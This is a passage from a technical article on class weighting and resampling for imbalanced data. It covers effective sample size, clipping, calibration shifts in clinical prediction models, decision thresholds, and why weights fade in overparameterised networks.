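Weights also can't correct a sample that differs from the population in ways nobody recorded. King and Zeng give the example of comparing all the liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without liver cancer. Besides having cancer, the patients differ in having sought care, found the right specialist and had the right tests. Weighting the data to match the true proportion of cancer cases doesn't remove those other differences.

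### What unequal weights cost in precision

*Stratified Learning* (2021) notes that importance weighting can reduce bias while greatly increasing variance. The statistician Leslie Kish worked out a simple measure of the cost in the 1960s. If every observation has the same variance σ², the variance of a weighted average is σ² Σw² / (Σw)². An ordinary average of m observations has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

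$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With inverse-frequency weights, the hospital's sum of weights is 10,000 and the sum of squared weights is about 25,536, so the effective sample size is 3,916. A weighted average over all 10,000 patient records is therefore only as precise as an average over 3,916 equally weighted ones. With inverse square root weights, the effective sample size would be 8,129. Cui and colleagues' similarly named effective number is a different quantity.

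Dividing 10,000 by 3,916 gives 2.55, which statisticians call the design effect. In An and colleagues' comparison, the variance of the gradients was 0.64 with weighting and 0.25 with resampling, which is about the same ratio.

The figure describes an average over everyone. The 1,100 ill patients all have the same weight, so an average over them alone is exactly as precise as before. Kish's formula also assumes that outcomes vary equally everywhere, and Zipf and Valliant (2025), in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, show how wrong it can be when that assumption fails. They drew a sample of mental health organisations in which those with more beds had a higher chance of selection. Kish's formula gave a design effect of 6.26, which would make the sample only as precise as a simple random sample about a sixth of its size. A formula that took account of how closely spending follows the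 number of beds gave 0.71, so for estimating total spending the sample was more precise than a simple random sample of the same size.

### Clipping, and whom it affects

A few very large weights can sharply reduce the effective sample size. Suppose only 10 of the hospital's 10,000 records belong to people over 90, but 5% of patients at a new clinic will be that old. Their importance weight is 0.05/0.001 = 50, everyone else's is 0.95, and the effective sample size falls to 2,938. If one of the ten has the wrong diagnosis on file, that mistake counts as much as about 50 ordinary records. The weight is also uncertain. By chance, the hospital could easily have had 6 such records, which would make the weight 83, or 14, which would make it 36. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing work assumes either that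 the weights have an upper limit or that they are known exactly.

Practitioners therefore often clip weights, replacing any weight above a chosen cap with the cap. Kimura and Hino describe two smoother alternatives. One raises every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. The other divides Q by a mixture of P and Q instead of P alone, which keeps every weight below 1/λ, where λ is Q's share of the mixture. The table shows what each method does to the ten patients over 90.

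| Method | Weight of each patient over 90 | Their share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| Full importance weights | 50 | 5% | 2,938 |
| Clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.0% | 9,185 |
| Square root (λ = 0.5) | 7.1 | 0.7% | 9,629 |
| Mixture (λ = 0.1) | 8.5 | 0.9% | 9,426 |

All three methods recover most of the lost precision by removing at least four fifths of the influence that the full weights gave to people over 90. A cap of 10 amounts to training the model for a clinic where 1% of patients are over 90, when the real figure is 5%. Any cap affects only the largest weights, which under importance weighting belong to the people whom the records under-represent most. Something similar can happen with weights by group and label. If the hospital gave its four cells equal total weight, each ill patient in group B would get a weight of 8.33,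 and no other patient would get more than 3.13. A cap of 5 would then change only the weights of ill patients in group B, cutting their share of the total weight from 25% to 17%.

Clipping may still be the right decision, even for the people it affects. A model can't learn much about illness after 90 from ten patients, and one that memorises their peculiarities may serve the clinic's other old patients worse than one that relies on what it learned from people in their eighties. There is no general rule for how far to limit the weights. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains that the best power depends on things the user doesn't know, including how noisy the data are, how severe the shift is and how accurately the weights were estimated. People often choose by testing several values on held-out records, weighting the errors there by Q/P as well. With only ten patients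 over 90 in the whole data set, that test is very noisy. Collecting 200 more records from people over 90, as a survey designer would, is a much better fix if the hospital can afford it.

### Three reasons for the same number

Suppose the hospital gives each person in group B four times the weight of each person in group A. It could have at least three quite different reasons.

The sample may misrepresent the population. If half of the new clinic's patients will come from group B, the covariate shift weights above are 2.5 and 0.625, a ratio of 4. That half will come from group B is a factual claim that could be disproved by the clinic's register.

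Or errors may do more harm in group B. Perhaps its members live far from the hospital, and those sent home because of a model error come back only when they are much sicker. Some of this is also factual, such as how late they return. But someone has to judge how bad a late diagnosis is compared with an unnecessary test, and that judgment can be built into the decision threshold as well as the weights.

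Or the hospital may think that group B deserves priority. It may have neglected these patients for decades and believe that it owes them better care now, even if its records are representative and an error harms everyone equally. The hospital can't use a register to justify that priority, so it has to defend that priority as a judgement about what it owes to whom.

The same weights produce the same training steps, and so the same model, whatever the reason for choosing them. But the reason determines when a weight should change. If group B turns out to be 40% of the clinic's patients, the ratio that corrects the sample falls from 4 to 2.67. If the hospital starts phoning everyone it sends home, the extra harm from an error in group B might almost disappear. Neither change affects whether the hospital owes group B priority. When more than one reason applies, the factors multiply. A group that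 is under-represented by a factor of 4 and suffers four times the harm from each error should get a weight of 16. An engineer who inherits a file containing only the number 4 can't tell whether it already accounts for both under-representation and harm.

Inverse-frequency weights fit none of these reasons well. As a correction to the sample, 8.09 is wrong for the hospital, because 11% of its patients really are ill. As a cost, it would mean that an error on an ill patient is 8.09 times as bad as one on a healthy patient. But if only 5% of next year's patients are ill, the same formula will give 19, although the illness will be no more dangerous. As a priority, it would mean that each ill patient deserves more attention when fewer patients are ill. Someone might hold that view, but probably few people who choose the "balanced" setting have considered it. The terminology adds to the confusion,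 since Cui and colleagues, like many others, call this kind of weighting "cost-sensitive" even when the weights come purely from counting.

Wang and colleagues make a related complaint, that existing schemes don't specify how losses should end up distributed across classes. They propose equal average loss in every class, and their method, which keeps adjusting the weights towards that goal, was the most accurate in their CIFAR-100 comparison. This target is at least explicit, but they derive it from the symmetry of networks trained on balanced data. A hospital would need a different argument for giving ill and healthy patients equal average losses.

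Software can keep the reasons for weighting a class separate. *Class-Attribute Priors* (Zhang, Li and colleagues) computes each class's training settings from several separate inputs, including how common the class is in the training data and how much it will matter when the model is in use. Software can count how common a class is, but a person has to specify how much it matters.

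## What correction does to predicted probabilities and decisions

If the hospital trains its model with the balanced weights, the model predicts a risk of about 30% for a patient whose true risk is 5%. The result is much the same if the hospital instead balances its data by dropping records of healthy patients or duplicating records of ill ones.

### How balancing multiplies the odds

Take all the patients who share the same features, and let p be the share of them who are ill. If the model gives all of them probability q, their average weighted loss under cross-entropy is

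$$-\,w_1\,p\,\ln q \;-\; w_0\,(1-p)\,\ln(1-q)$$

where w₁ is the weight of an ill patient and w₀ the weight of a healthy one. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the value of q with the lowest loss:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{w_1}{w_0}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of illness, so weighting multiplies every patient's odds by the ratio of the weights, here 8.09. A risk of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, or 0.053. Multiplying by 8.09 gives odds of 0.426, which is a probability of 30%.

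| True risk | 1% | 5% | 11% | 26% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability from the balanced model | 7.6% | 30% | 50% | 74% | 89% | 97% |

The gap is widest for a patient with a true risk of 26%, whose predicted probability is 48 points too high. The patients' ranking doesn't change, so the AUC stays the same despite the error.

If r is the weight ratio, this formula recovers the true risk:

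$$p = \frac{q}{q + r\,(1-q)}$$

For a patient with a predicted probability of 30%, the corrected probability is 0.30 / (0.30 + 8.09 × 0.70), or 5%. The correction subtracts ln 8.09, about 2.09, from the log-odds of every prediction.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a general version of this rule for any change in the share of positive cases. The proof relies on the label shift assumption, which random dropping and copying satisfy on average but SMOTE violates, because its invented patients change the mix of characteristics among the ill. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that the formula corrected the probabilities from tree-based models after undersampling but not after SMOTE. A hospital that has used SMOTE has to recalibrate instead by fitting a curve that maps the model's outputs to illness rates among patients kept out of training.

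### Turning costs into a threshold

The usual reason for wanting higher probabilities is that the model misses too many ill people at a threshold of 50%. But 50% is the right threshold only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Let c_FN be the cost of a miss and c_FP the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging a patient with risk p costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average, and not flagging that patient costs p × c_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

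$$p \;\ge\; \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) explain this in clinical terms in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, where a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of card fraud, refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate. Approving it loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud reaches 3.8%, but a $50 payment only at 23%. It can use the same model for both decisions if the model's probabilities are right.

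Thresholds are also easier to revise. Zhao notes that weighting takes more computation than adjusting a threshold, especially when the decision-maker can't specify the misclassification costs precisely. Weighting requires training another model for each new estimate of those costs, whereas changing a threshold takes only a moment.

### When a threshold can replace a weight

A balanced model with a 50% threshold flags everyone whose true risk is at least 11%, as does a well-calibrated model trained without weights and used with an 11% threshold. A weight ratio of r with a 50% threshold is equivalent to a threshold of 1/(1 + r) on the true risk, which minimizes expected harm when a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm. Elkan's rule converts a desired threshold into a weight. For example, multiplying the weight or number of healthy patients by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, gives software that always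 uses a 50% threshold the effect of a 10% threshold.

The hidden threshold can lead to very different decisions for different groups. A balanced model whose only input was the patient's group would predict a 47% probability of illness for everyone in A and 59% for everyone in B, the shares of ill patients in the undersampled records. At a 50% threshold, it would flag everyone in B and no one in A, only because the hidden threshold of 11% lies between the two groups' base rates.

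It is also easy to count the harm of a missed case twice. If an engineer balances the data to account for that harm and a doctor lowers the threshold to 11% for the same reason, the hospital will flag everyone whose true risk is above 1.5%. That cutoff would be right if a miss were about 65 times as bad as a false alarm.

The equivalence holds exactly only if the model can fit the true risk of every kind of patient and has enough data to do so. Suppose instead that the hospital wants a decision tree with a single question, and can choose between two tests:

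| | Scan | Blood test |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who test positive | 400, of whom 360 are ill | 5,000, of whom 1,000 are ill |
| Patients who test negative | 9,600, of whom 740 are ill | 5,000, of whom 100 are ill |

The scan is the better test to split on under ordinary cross-entropy loss, but the blood test is better under balanced weights. If a miss is 8.09 times as bad as a false alarm, the scan tree with an 11% threshold flags only the 400 people with a positive scan. It makes 40 false alarms and misses 740 ill patients, which is as bad as 6,027 false alarms. The blood-test tree makes 4,000 false alarms and misses 100 patients, which is as bad as 4,809 false alarms. Here the weights led to a better model, and no threshold on the scan tree would have matched it. The weights would be less necessary for a tree that could use both tests.

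Elkan expected such effects to be small in full-sized trees, and proved that under one rule for choosing questions, the balance of classes has no effect on the tree's structure. Pruning, which cuts back branches that seem not to help, is more sensitive. When one class is rare, a standard algorithm often prunes the tree down to a single node that calls everything common. Elkan's advice was to train on the data as they are and then apply the cost-based threshold to the estimated probabilities. (In large neural networks, the effect of weights can fade as training continues.)

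### What happened with clinical data

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested the effect of balancing using data from 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours in or near the ovaries, of which 20% were malignant. Their logistic regression models used age, tumour size and the number of small growths inside the tumour. They trained the models on 2,695 of the women, with the original data and after undersampling, copying malignant cases or SMOTE, then tested every version on the other 674.

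The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout, but the predicted probabilities differed. The calibration intercept is the amount one has to add to a model's log-odds to make its predictions right on average, so a negative value means the predictions are too high. The intercept was 0.06 without correction and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. The training data had 2,177 benign tumours and 518 malignant ones, so the odds rule predicts an intercept of −ln(2,177/518), or −1.44.

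At a 50% threshold, the uncorrected model found only 31% of the malignant tumours. Results like this lead people to balance their data. Lowering the model's threshold to 19.2%, the malignant share of the training data, worked about as well as balancing. With either method, the models found 69% to 75% of malignant tumours and correctly identified 74% to 78% of benign ones.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, each multiplied by t/(1 − t) for a threshold of t. At thresholds of 30% or more, the balanced models had negative net benefit, so referring nobody for surgery would have been better than using them. By the odds rule, when such a model predicts a 30% risk for a woman, her true risk is about 9%. A surgeon who relied on the model to operate only above 30% would operate on many women whose true risk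 is well below that.

Koch Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison on ten clinical data sets with more than 600,000 patients, using models ranging from logistic regression to neural networks. They invited the creators of several published models to retrain them, changing only the class balance. AUC fell by a median of 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method. One data set, which closely resembles the hospital's case, covered 4,407 people with chest pain, 11.1% of whom had obstructed coronary arteries. Balancing left the AUC of the basic logistic regression at 0.75 or 0.76 but moved its calibration intercept from 0.05 to about −2.1.

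The odds rule predicts these shifts closely. The table includes simulations in which van den Goorbergh and colleagues set the share of positive cases.

| | Positive cases | Predicted intercept | Intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian tumours (van den Goorbergh and colleagues) | 19.2% | −1.44 | −1.32 to −1.50 |
| Coronary disease (Koch Andersen and colleagues) | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.05 to −2.12 |
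| Simulation (van den Goorbergh and colleagues) | 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| Simulation (van den Goorbergh and colleagues) | 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Leaving the data unbalanced doesn't guarantee good probabilities. In Koch Andersen and colleagues' study, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care had an intercept of −2.73 before any balancing. A logistic regression for cardiovascular death had an intercept of −3.30 without correction and −3.29 with oversampling. The uncorrected regression looks as if it already included class weights, though Koch Andersen and colleagues don't mention any.

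On the blood-sugar data, undersampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91, the study's one clear gain in ranking, but it lowered AUPRC from 0.22 to 0.19 and made the probabilities much worse. Koch Andersen and colleagues conclude that people can typically get the benefits of balancing by adjusting the threshold.

Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues explain the shift mathematically in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* and give a formula that corrects for it. In simulations and on data from the International Stroke Trial, the corrected models ranked patients as well as the balanced ones and were generally better calibrated. The researchers conclude that random resampling does not generally improve AUC.

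### Flexible models are less predictable

The odds rule describes logistic regression so well partly because the model's intercept can absorb the whole shift. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) also tested more flexible models. They simulated 18 scenarios with 2,000 data sets each, and combined six learning algorithms with four corrections or none. In every scenario, the uncorrected models were at least as well calibrated as the corrected ones.

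When only 2% of cases were positive, every correction improved how well random forests and support vector machines ranked cases, but worsened ranking for XGBoost. Recalibration removed the average overestimate but often left predictions too extreme. In a few scenarios, undersampled forests and support vector machines still performed slightly better than uncorrected ones after recalibration. Carriero and colleagues ask researchers to consider whether such a small gain justifies discarding a large share of patients' data.

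They then predicted deaths among 34,098 intensive-care patients in Boston, training on 976 of them. All the corrected models overestimated risk. The uncorrected random forest had the highest AUC, and only the support vector machine ranked patients slightly better after correction.

Copying or weighting patients hardly affects some tree-based models. Liu compared random forests and gradient boosting on five data sets. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.052 without correction, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.064 with copying, but 0.186 with undersampling. A likely reason, at least for forests, is that a fully grown tree keeps splitting the data until all patients at the end of each branch have the same label. Copying or weighting a patient there changes nothing, whereas dropping healthy patients changes which branches exist.

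Liu attributes the worst result, a gap of 0.395 on data with only 34 rare cases, mainly to the tiny training set that undersampling left. The evidence is a control model trained on about 50 records, which did equally badly. But those records were also balanced, so the control can't separate the effect of a small sample from the effect of balancing.

Correction did slightly improve average AUC in Liu's figures, from 0.850 to 0.861 with class weights and to 0.867 with SMOTE. Recalibrating the SMOTE models cut their calibration gap to 0.021, well below that of the uncorrected models, but AUC fell to 0.848, partly because recalibration used 30% of the training data.

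### A study with much larger gains

In *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*, Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023) predicted which of 7,570 urology patients would be readmitted unexpectedly within 30 days; 10% were. The AUC of a random forest rose from 0.82 to 0.93 with SMOTE and to 0.96 with ADASYN.

These scores are probably too high. Welvaars and colleagues set aside an untouched test set, but their published figures seem to come from cross-validation within the resampled data. After undersampling, their logistic regression found 66% of readmissions, and 70% of the patients it flagged were readmitted. If 10% of the test patients had been readmitted, it would have flagged only about 3% of the others, which would normally mean an AUC above 0.8, but they report 0.77. If half had been readmitted, it would have flagged 28% of the others, which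 fits 0.77 well.

The comparison across methods also suggests that near-copies shared between training and test data inflated the AUC. Undersampling creates no such copies, and it raised the random forest's AUC only to 0.83. *Risk factors and a predictive model for steinstrasse formation* (2026), on a complication of kidney-stone treatment in children, reports a similar jump in cross-validated AUC, from 0.89 to 0.99 with SMOTE, and calls such estimates inflated.

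Welvaars and colleagues found that resampled models overestimated risk. They argue that such models can still be useful when doctors only need to pick out patients at very high or very low risk. A good ranking is enough for that purpose, but this justifies resampling only if resampling improves the ranking.

Medical opinion remains unsettled. *Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models* (2025), the protocol for a planned review, says the evidence comparing resampling with its alternatives is inconclusive. *IHIT-BED* (2025), which describes a model for detecting bacteria in the blood, cites the risk of miscalibration as a reason for leaving its data unbalanced.

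### Choosing and learning

So far, the case against weights has been that changing the threshold can usually achieve the same result. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) also argue that weights can make a model worse at what they are supposed to improve. Many engineers assume that if missing pneumonia does the most harm, a model should train on a loss that reflects this, so that it learns what matters most. Autor and colleagues call this the aligned learning premise.

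They tested it with neural networks on chest X-rays and on CIFAR photographs. In each main experiment, one class had 99 times the weight of any other. They trained some networks with these weights. They trained others without weights and adjusted the probabilities afterwards, using the odds rule for several classes:

$$p_y = \frac{w_y\,q_y}{\sum_k w_k\,q_k}$$

Here q_k is the unweighted network's probability for class k, and w_k is that class's weight. Autor and colleagues then scored both kinds of network by their weighted loss on test images, which should favour weighted training. They also scored the final classifications, counting each correct one by its class weight. To keep the comparison fair, they scaled the weights so that a network using only the class frequencies would have the same loss with or without them. The table shows averages over five runs.

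| Class with 99 times the weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Reduction in loss | Improvement in classification score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% | 0.1% |
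| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% | 0.9% |

Training without weights gave a lower weighted loss every time. In every row except infiltration, the worst of its five runs beat the best run of weighted training. It also beat weighted training by 3.7% when the X-ray weights were inversely proportional to class frequency. The classifications improved less, and did not improve at all for two of the four lung and heart conditions.

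Autor and colleagues explain this by treating training as two tasks, learning and choosing. Learning means telling apart cases with different risks, and choosing means turning what the network has learned into an output. Weights have the right effect on choosing because they raise the odds by the right factor. But they can weaken the pressure to learn, because the network can keep its loss low by giving nearly everyone a high probability of the heavily weighted class.

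Heavy class weights can shrink the benefit of telling high-risk and low-risk patients apart. Suppose a group of patients has an average risk of 40%, but half of them are at 20% and the other half at 60%. With weights of 99 to 1, the best outputs for the two halves are 96% and 99.3%. A network that can't tell them apart gives everyone 98.5%, and its weighted loss is nearly as low. If the two weights are scaled to average 1, telling the halves apart lowers the expected loss by 0.005. Without weights, it lowers the loss by 0.086, about 19 times as much.

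This explanation seems incomplete, though. Someone who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm should flag everyone whose risk is above 1%, and so has little use for the difference between 20% and 60%. Close to 1%, the weights slightly increase the reward for learning to distinguish between patients. For example, splitting patients with an average risk of 1% into halves at 0.1% and 1.9% lowers the weighted loss by 0.0057 and the ordinary loss by 0.0050. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weights strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities. In this example, the weights favour the distinctions that matter for the decision, so one might have expected them to help.

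Weighted training could in principle have produced the adjusted predictions, because adding ln 99 to one of the unweighted network's final outputs, before they become probabilities, gives exactly those. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, weighted training would therefore do at least as well. The shortfall must come from limited data or from the path that gradient descent takes.

Noise is a plausible cause. Pneumonia made up 0.3% of the training images, and at that rate, by Kish's formula, weights of 99 to 1 would cut the effective sample size to about 5.5% of the real one. Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation, the classical result that unweighted estimates are more precise when the noise is the same everywhere. They reject it because unweighted training should then have won even without the adjustment, and it did not. But unadjusted predictions have the wrong odds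 for the weighted loss and would score badly however precise they were, so noise could still account for much of the result.

It is hard to know how far the finding extends. The experiments covered two image tasks and mostly one extreme ratio, and Autor and colleagues leave out fairness and changes in the population. They report that earlier work on two-class problems broadly agreed with theirs, but that weighted training did clearly worse with many classes. Weights can improve what a very simple model learns, as the single-question tree shows, and Carriero and colleagues' forests and support vector machines sometimes ranked cases better after balancing. The finding is a good reason to try unweighted training first, but it doesn't show that weights always do harm.

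It also casts doubt on some of the successes of weighting. Cui and colleagues' weights raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the training set was imbalanced and the test set was balanced. The unweighted network's probabilities therefore reflected the wrong class frequencies, and Cui and colleagues did not adjust them. Autor and colleagues also found that weighted training beat unweighted training when they left out the adjustment. Some or all of Cui and colleagues' gain may have come from better choices of which class to predict, and correcting the probabilities after training could have produced that gain without weights.

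## When weights stop mattering in large neural networks

The odds rule assumes that some patients with the same features are ill and others are healthy, so the model has to settle on a probability in between. A large neural network often doesn't have to, because it may be overparameterised, meaning it has enough adjustable numbers to fit every training example. It can then give every ill patient in the training data a probability of illness near 100% and every healthy one a probability near 0%. The loss on each record is almost zero, so multiplying it by 8.09 changes little.

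Many settings of the network fit the training data this well, and they give different predictions for new patients. Weights could still affect which of these settings training reaches, but researchers have proved that for simple models this effect fades away as training continues.

### Two patients and a boundary

Suppose the training data contain only two patients. The ill one has results of 1 on test x and 0 on test y, and the healthy one has the reverse. A model computes the log-odds of illness as ax − by and predicts illness when this score is positive. Training starts with a and b at zero. The ill patient's score is a and the healthy patient's is −b, so the loss falls as a and b grow.

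With cross-entropy, a step of size η raises a by ηw/(1 + eᵃ), where w is the ill patient's weight, and raises b by η/(1 + eᵇ). The steps shrink as the scores grow, and after many steps, t,

$$a \approx \ln(w\,\eta\,t), \qquad b \approx \ln(\eta\,t)$$

A weight of 4 therefore adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the ill patient's score, as the odds rule would. But both scores keep growing, because a more extreme score always lowers the loss further. The boundary between "ill" and "healthy" is the line ax = by, which depends only on the ratio of a to b. As the scores grow, the constant gap of 1.39 has less and less effect on that ratio. The table uses a step size of 0.1.

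| Steps | a (weight 4) | b (weight 1) | Boundary's distance from the ill patient, divided by its distance from the healthy one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.34 | 0.45 | 3.00 |
| 100 | 3.64 | 2.19 | 1.66 |
| 10,000 | 8.29 | 6.90 | 1.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.90 | 11.51 | 1.12 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 19.81 | 18.42 | 1.08 |

With equal weights, the boundary stays equally far from both patients. The weight of 4 pushes it towards the healthy patient at first, but the boundary then drifts back to where it would have been without the weight.

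This final position is the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent with the logistic loss approaches this boundary whenever a linear model can classify every training example correctly. Only the nearest examples, called support vectors, determine its position. If the hospital adds a second ill patient with results of 3 and 0 and gives that patient a weight of 1,000, the new patient dominates training until *a* reaches about 4. After that, the first ill patient has more influence on training, and the boundary approaches the same position as before.

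Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extended the proof to fixed weights. They found that weights change how fast a linear model approaches the limit, and that extra weight on examples near the boundary can speed up convergence. They also showed that weights keep their effect when no linear boundary can separate the two classes. This is why class weights permanently change an ordinary logistic regression on clinical data whose classes overlap.

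The theory has limits. Soudry and colleagues note that other optimisers, such as Adam, can lead to a different boundary. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) shows that the boundary also depends on how fast training adjusts the model's intercept. The proofs are weaker for deep networks, although *Position* (2026) describes experiments in which the margin kept growing after a network had fitted all its training images. Convergence is also extremely slow. In the two-patient example, the weight of 4 still shifts the boundary noticeably after a million steps.

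### Cats, dogs and 17 sets of weights

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether real networks behave this way. They trained convolutional networks, a standard type for images, to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs, and trained nine networks with each weighting for 1,000 passes through the data.

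Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labelled as dogs, but by the end there was no clear relationship. For each of the 17 weightings, nine networks voted on the label of each test image, and on average 82% of the weightings agreed. Among networks that differed only in their random starting point, 78% agreed. Voting removes some of the randomness, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that even enormous changes in the weights affected the labels little more than the random starting point did.

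The result held when Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the training images the wrong label, because the network memorised the errors. It also held when they removed many of the images of one animal and used weights to compensate. The networks still favoured the more common animal.

They found a similar pattern in BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the most extreme weights, though, its predictions took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. People typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so weights would still have a large effect in normal use.

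### Weights that change during training

Adjusting the weights during training often fails to avoid the problem too, as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. Their theorems cover any method that gives each example a weight at each step and minimises the weighted loss. This includes most forms of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains against the worst case in a stated set of reweightings.

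The argument is simplest for a linear model that predicts a number and minimises the squared error. Each training step changes the model's parameters by a combination of the training examples' features. The weights determine how much each example contributes to that combination, but they can't add a direction that isn't in the data. If the model has more parameters than examples, and no example's features are a combination of the others', exactly one of the parameter settings that training can reach fits every example. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero must therefore reach that setting.

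Zhai and colleagues trained a model on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, training with fixed example weights, and a distributionally robust optimization (DRO) method all converged to the same parameters.

The theorems assume that each example's weight settles at a value above zero, and that training takes small steps and continues indefinitely. They also assume that the model is linear or an extremely wide network of a kind that behaves almost like a linear model. For classification, the results for wide networks also require a penalty on large parameters. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that findings about such wide networks may not carry over to ordinary ones. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) later showed that, for linear classifiers, the weights needn't settle as long as they stay within fixed bounds and the loss goes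 to zero.

### Stopping early or penalising large parameters

The simplest way to preserve the effect of weights is to stop training before that effect fades. Zhao and Thrampoulidis calculated how much time this allows in a simplified two-layer model in which half the classes are 10 times as common as the others. Without weights, the model takes 3.2 times as long to tell the rare classes apart as to tell the common ones apart. With weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency, the slowest distinction takes 1.13 times as long as the fastest, and this ratio never exceeds 1.41, however rare the rare classes are. The weighted and unweighted models eventually reach the same fit, so the weights help only if training stops before then.

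An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss, also preserves the weight's influence. It stops the scores from growing indefinitely, so the constant that the weight contributes never becomes negligible. In the two-patient example, adding 0.05 × (a² + b²) to the loss leaves the boundary permanently 1.62 times as far from the ill patient as from the healthy one. With a penalty a hundred times smaller, the ratio is 1.23.

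The effect of a weight of 4 therefore depends on the strength of the penalty, which people usually choose for other reasons. Byrd and Lipton saw this in their networks and asked how to choose the penalty to get the intended weighting. Zhai and colleagues proved that in wide networks the penalty makes a real difference only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

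Byrd and Lipton found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect of weighting in their experiments. Weighting still had some effect in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, but they could not explain why.

These details probably explain some of the apparent conflict with earlier results, such as Cui and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, in which heavier weights cut accuracy by nine percentage points. A network trained for a fixed number of passes, or with a regularization penalty, may be far from the limit that the theorems describe.

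### Dropping common cases instead of weighting rare ones

Subsampling can succeed where weights fail, because it changes which examples the network has to fit. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied this by training networks to predict whether celebrities in photographs were blond. In these data, being blond was strongly associated with being a woman, and blond men were the smallest of the four cells defined by hair color and gender. The researchers gave every cell the same total weight and varied the size of the network.

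The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of test images in its worst cell. The largest networks fitted every training image and had better average accuracy, but they misclassified more than 60% of test images in their worst cell. In a second task, telling waterbirds from landbirds against misleading backgrounds, the error in the worst cell was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit all the training data.

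Sagawa and colleagues argue that a large network can use gender as a shortcut and memorise the few blond men as exceptions. Once it has memorised them, their loss is close to zero, so extra weight on them has little effect. A small network can't memorise so many exceptions, so the weights force it to learn what blond hair looks like. Dropping images from the common cells makes the shortcut less useful because the exceptions are then a large share of what remains. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small one trained on all of it with weights, both on average and in the worst cell.

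Cutting the data to four equal cells would leave the hospital with only 1,200 records, which may be too few to train a large network from scratch.

### Changing the margin

Researchers have also changed the loss itself so that rare classes get a wider margin. Logit adjustment, which Menon and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds a constant to each class's score during training:

$$\ell = -\ln \frac{e^{\,f_y+\tau\ln\pi_y}}{\sum_k e^{\,f_k+\tau\ln\pi_k}}$$

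Here f_k is the network's score for class k before it becomes a probability, π_k is that class's share of the training data, y is the true class, and τ is a strength setting, often 1. For the hospital, the adjustment lowers every patient's log-odds of illness by 2.09 during training, so an ill patient's score must be 2.09 higher to achieve the same loss. The hospital leaves out the adjustment when it uses the network on new patients, which raises their predicted odds as much as balanced weights would.

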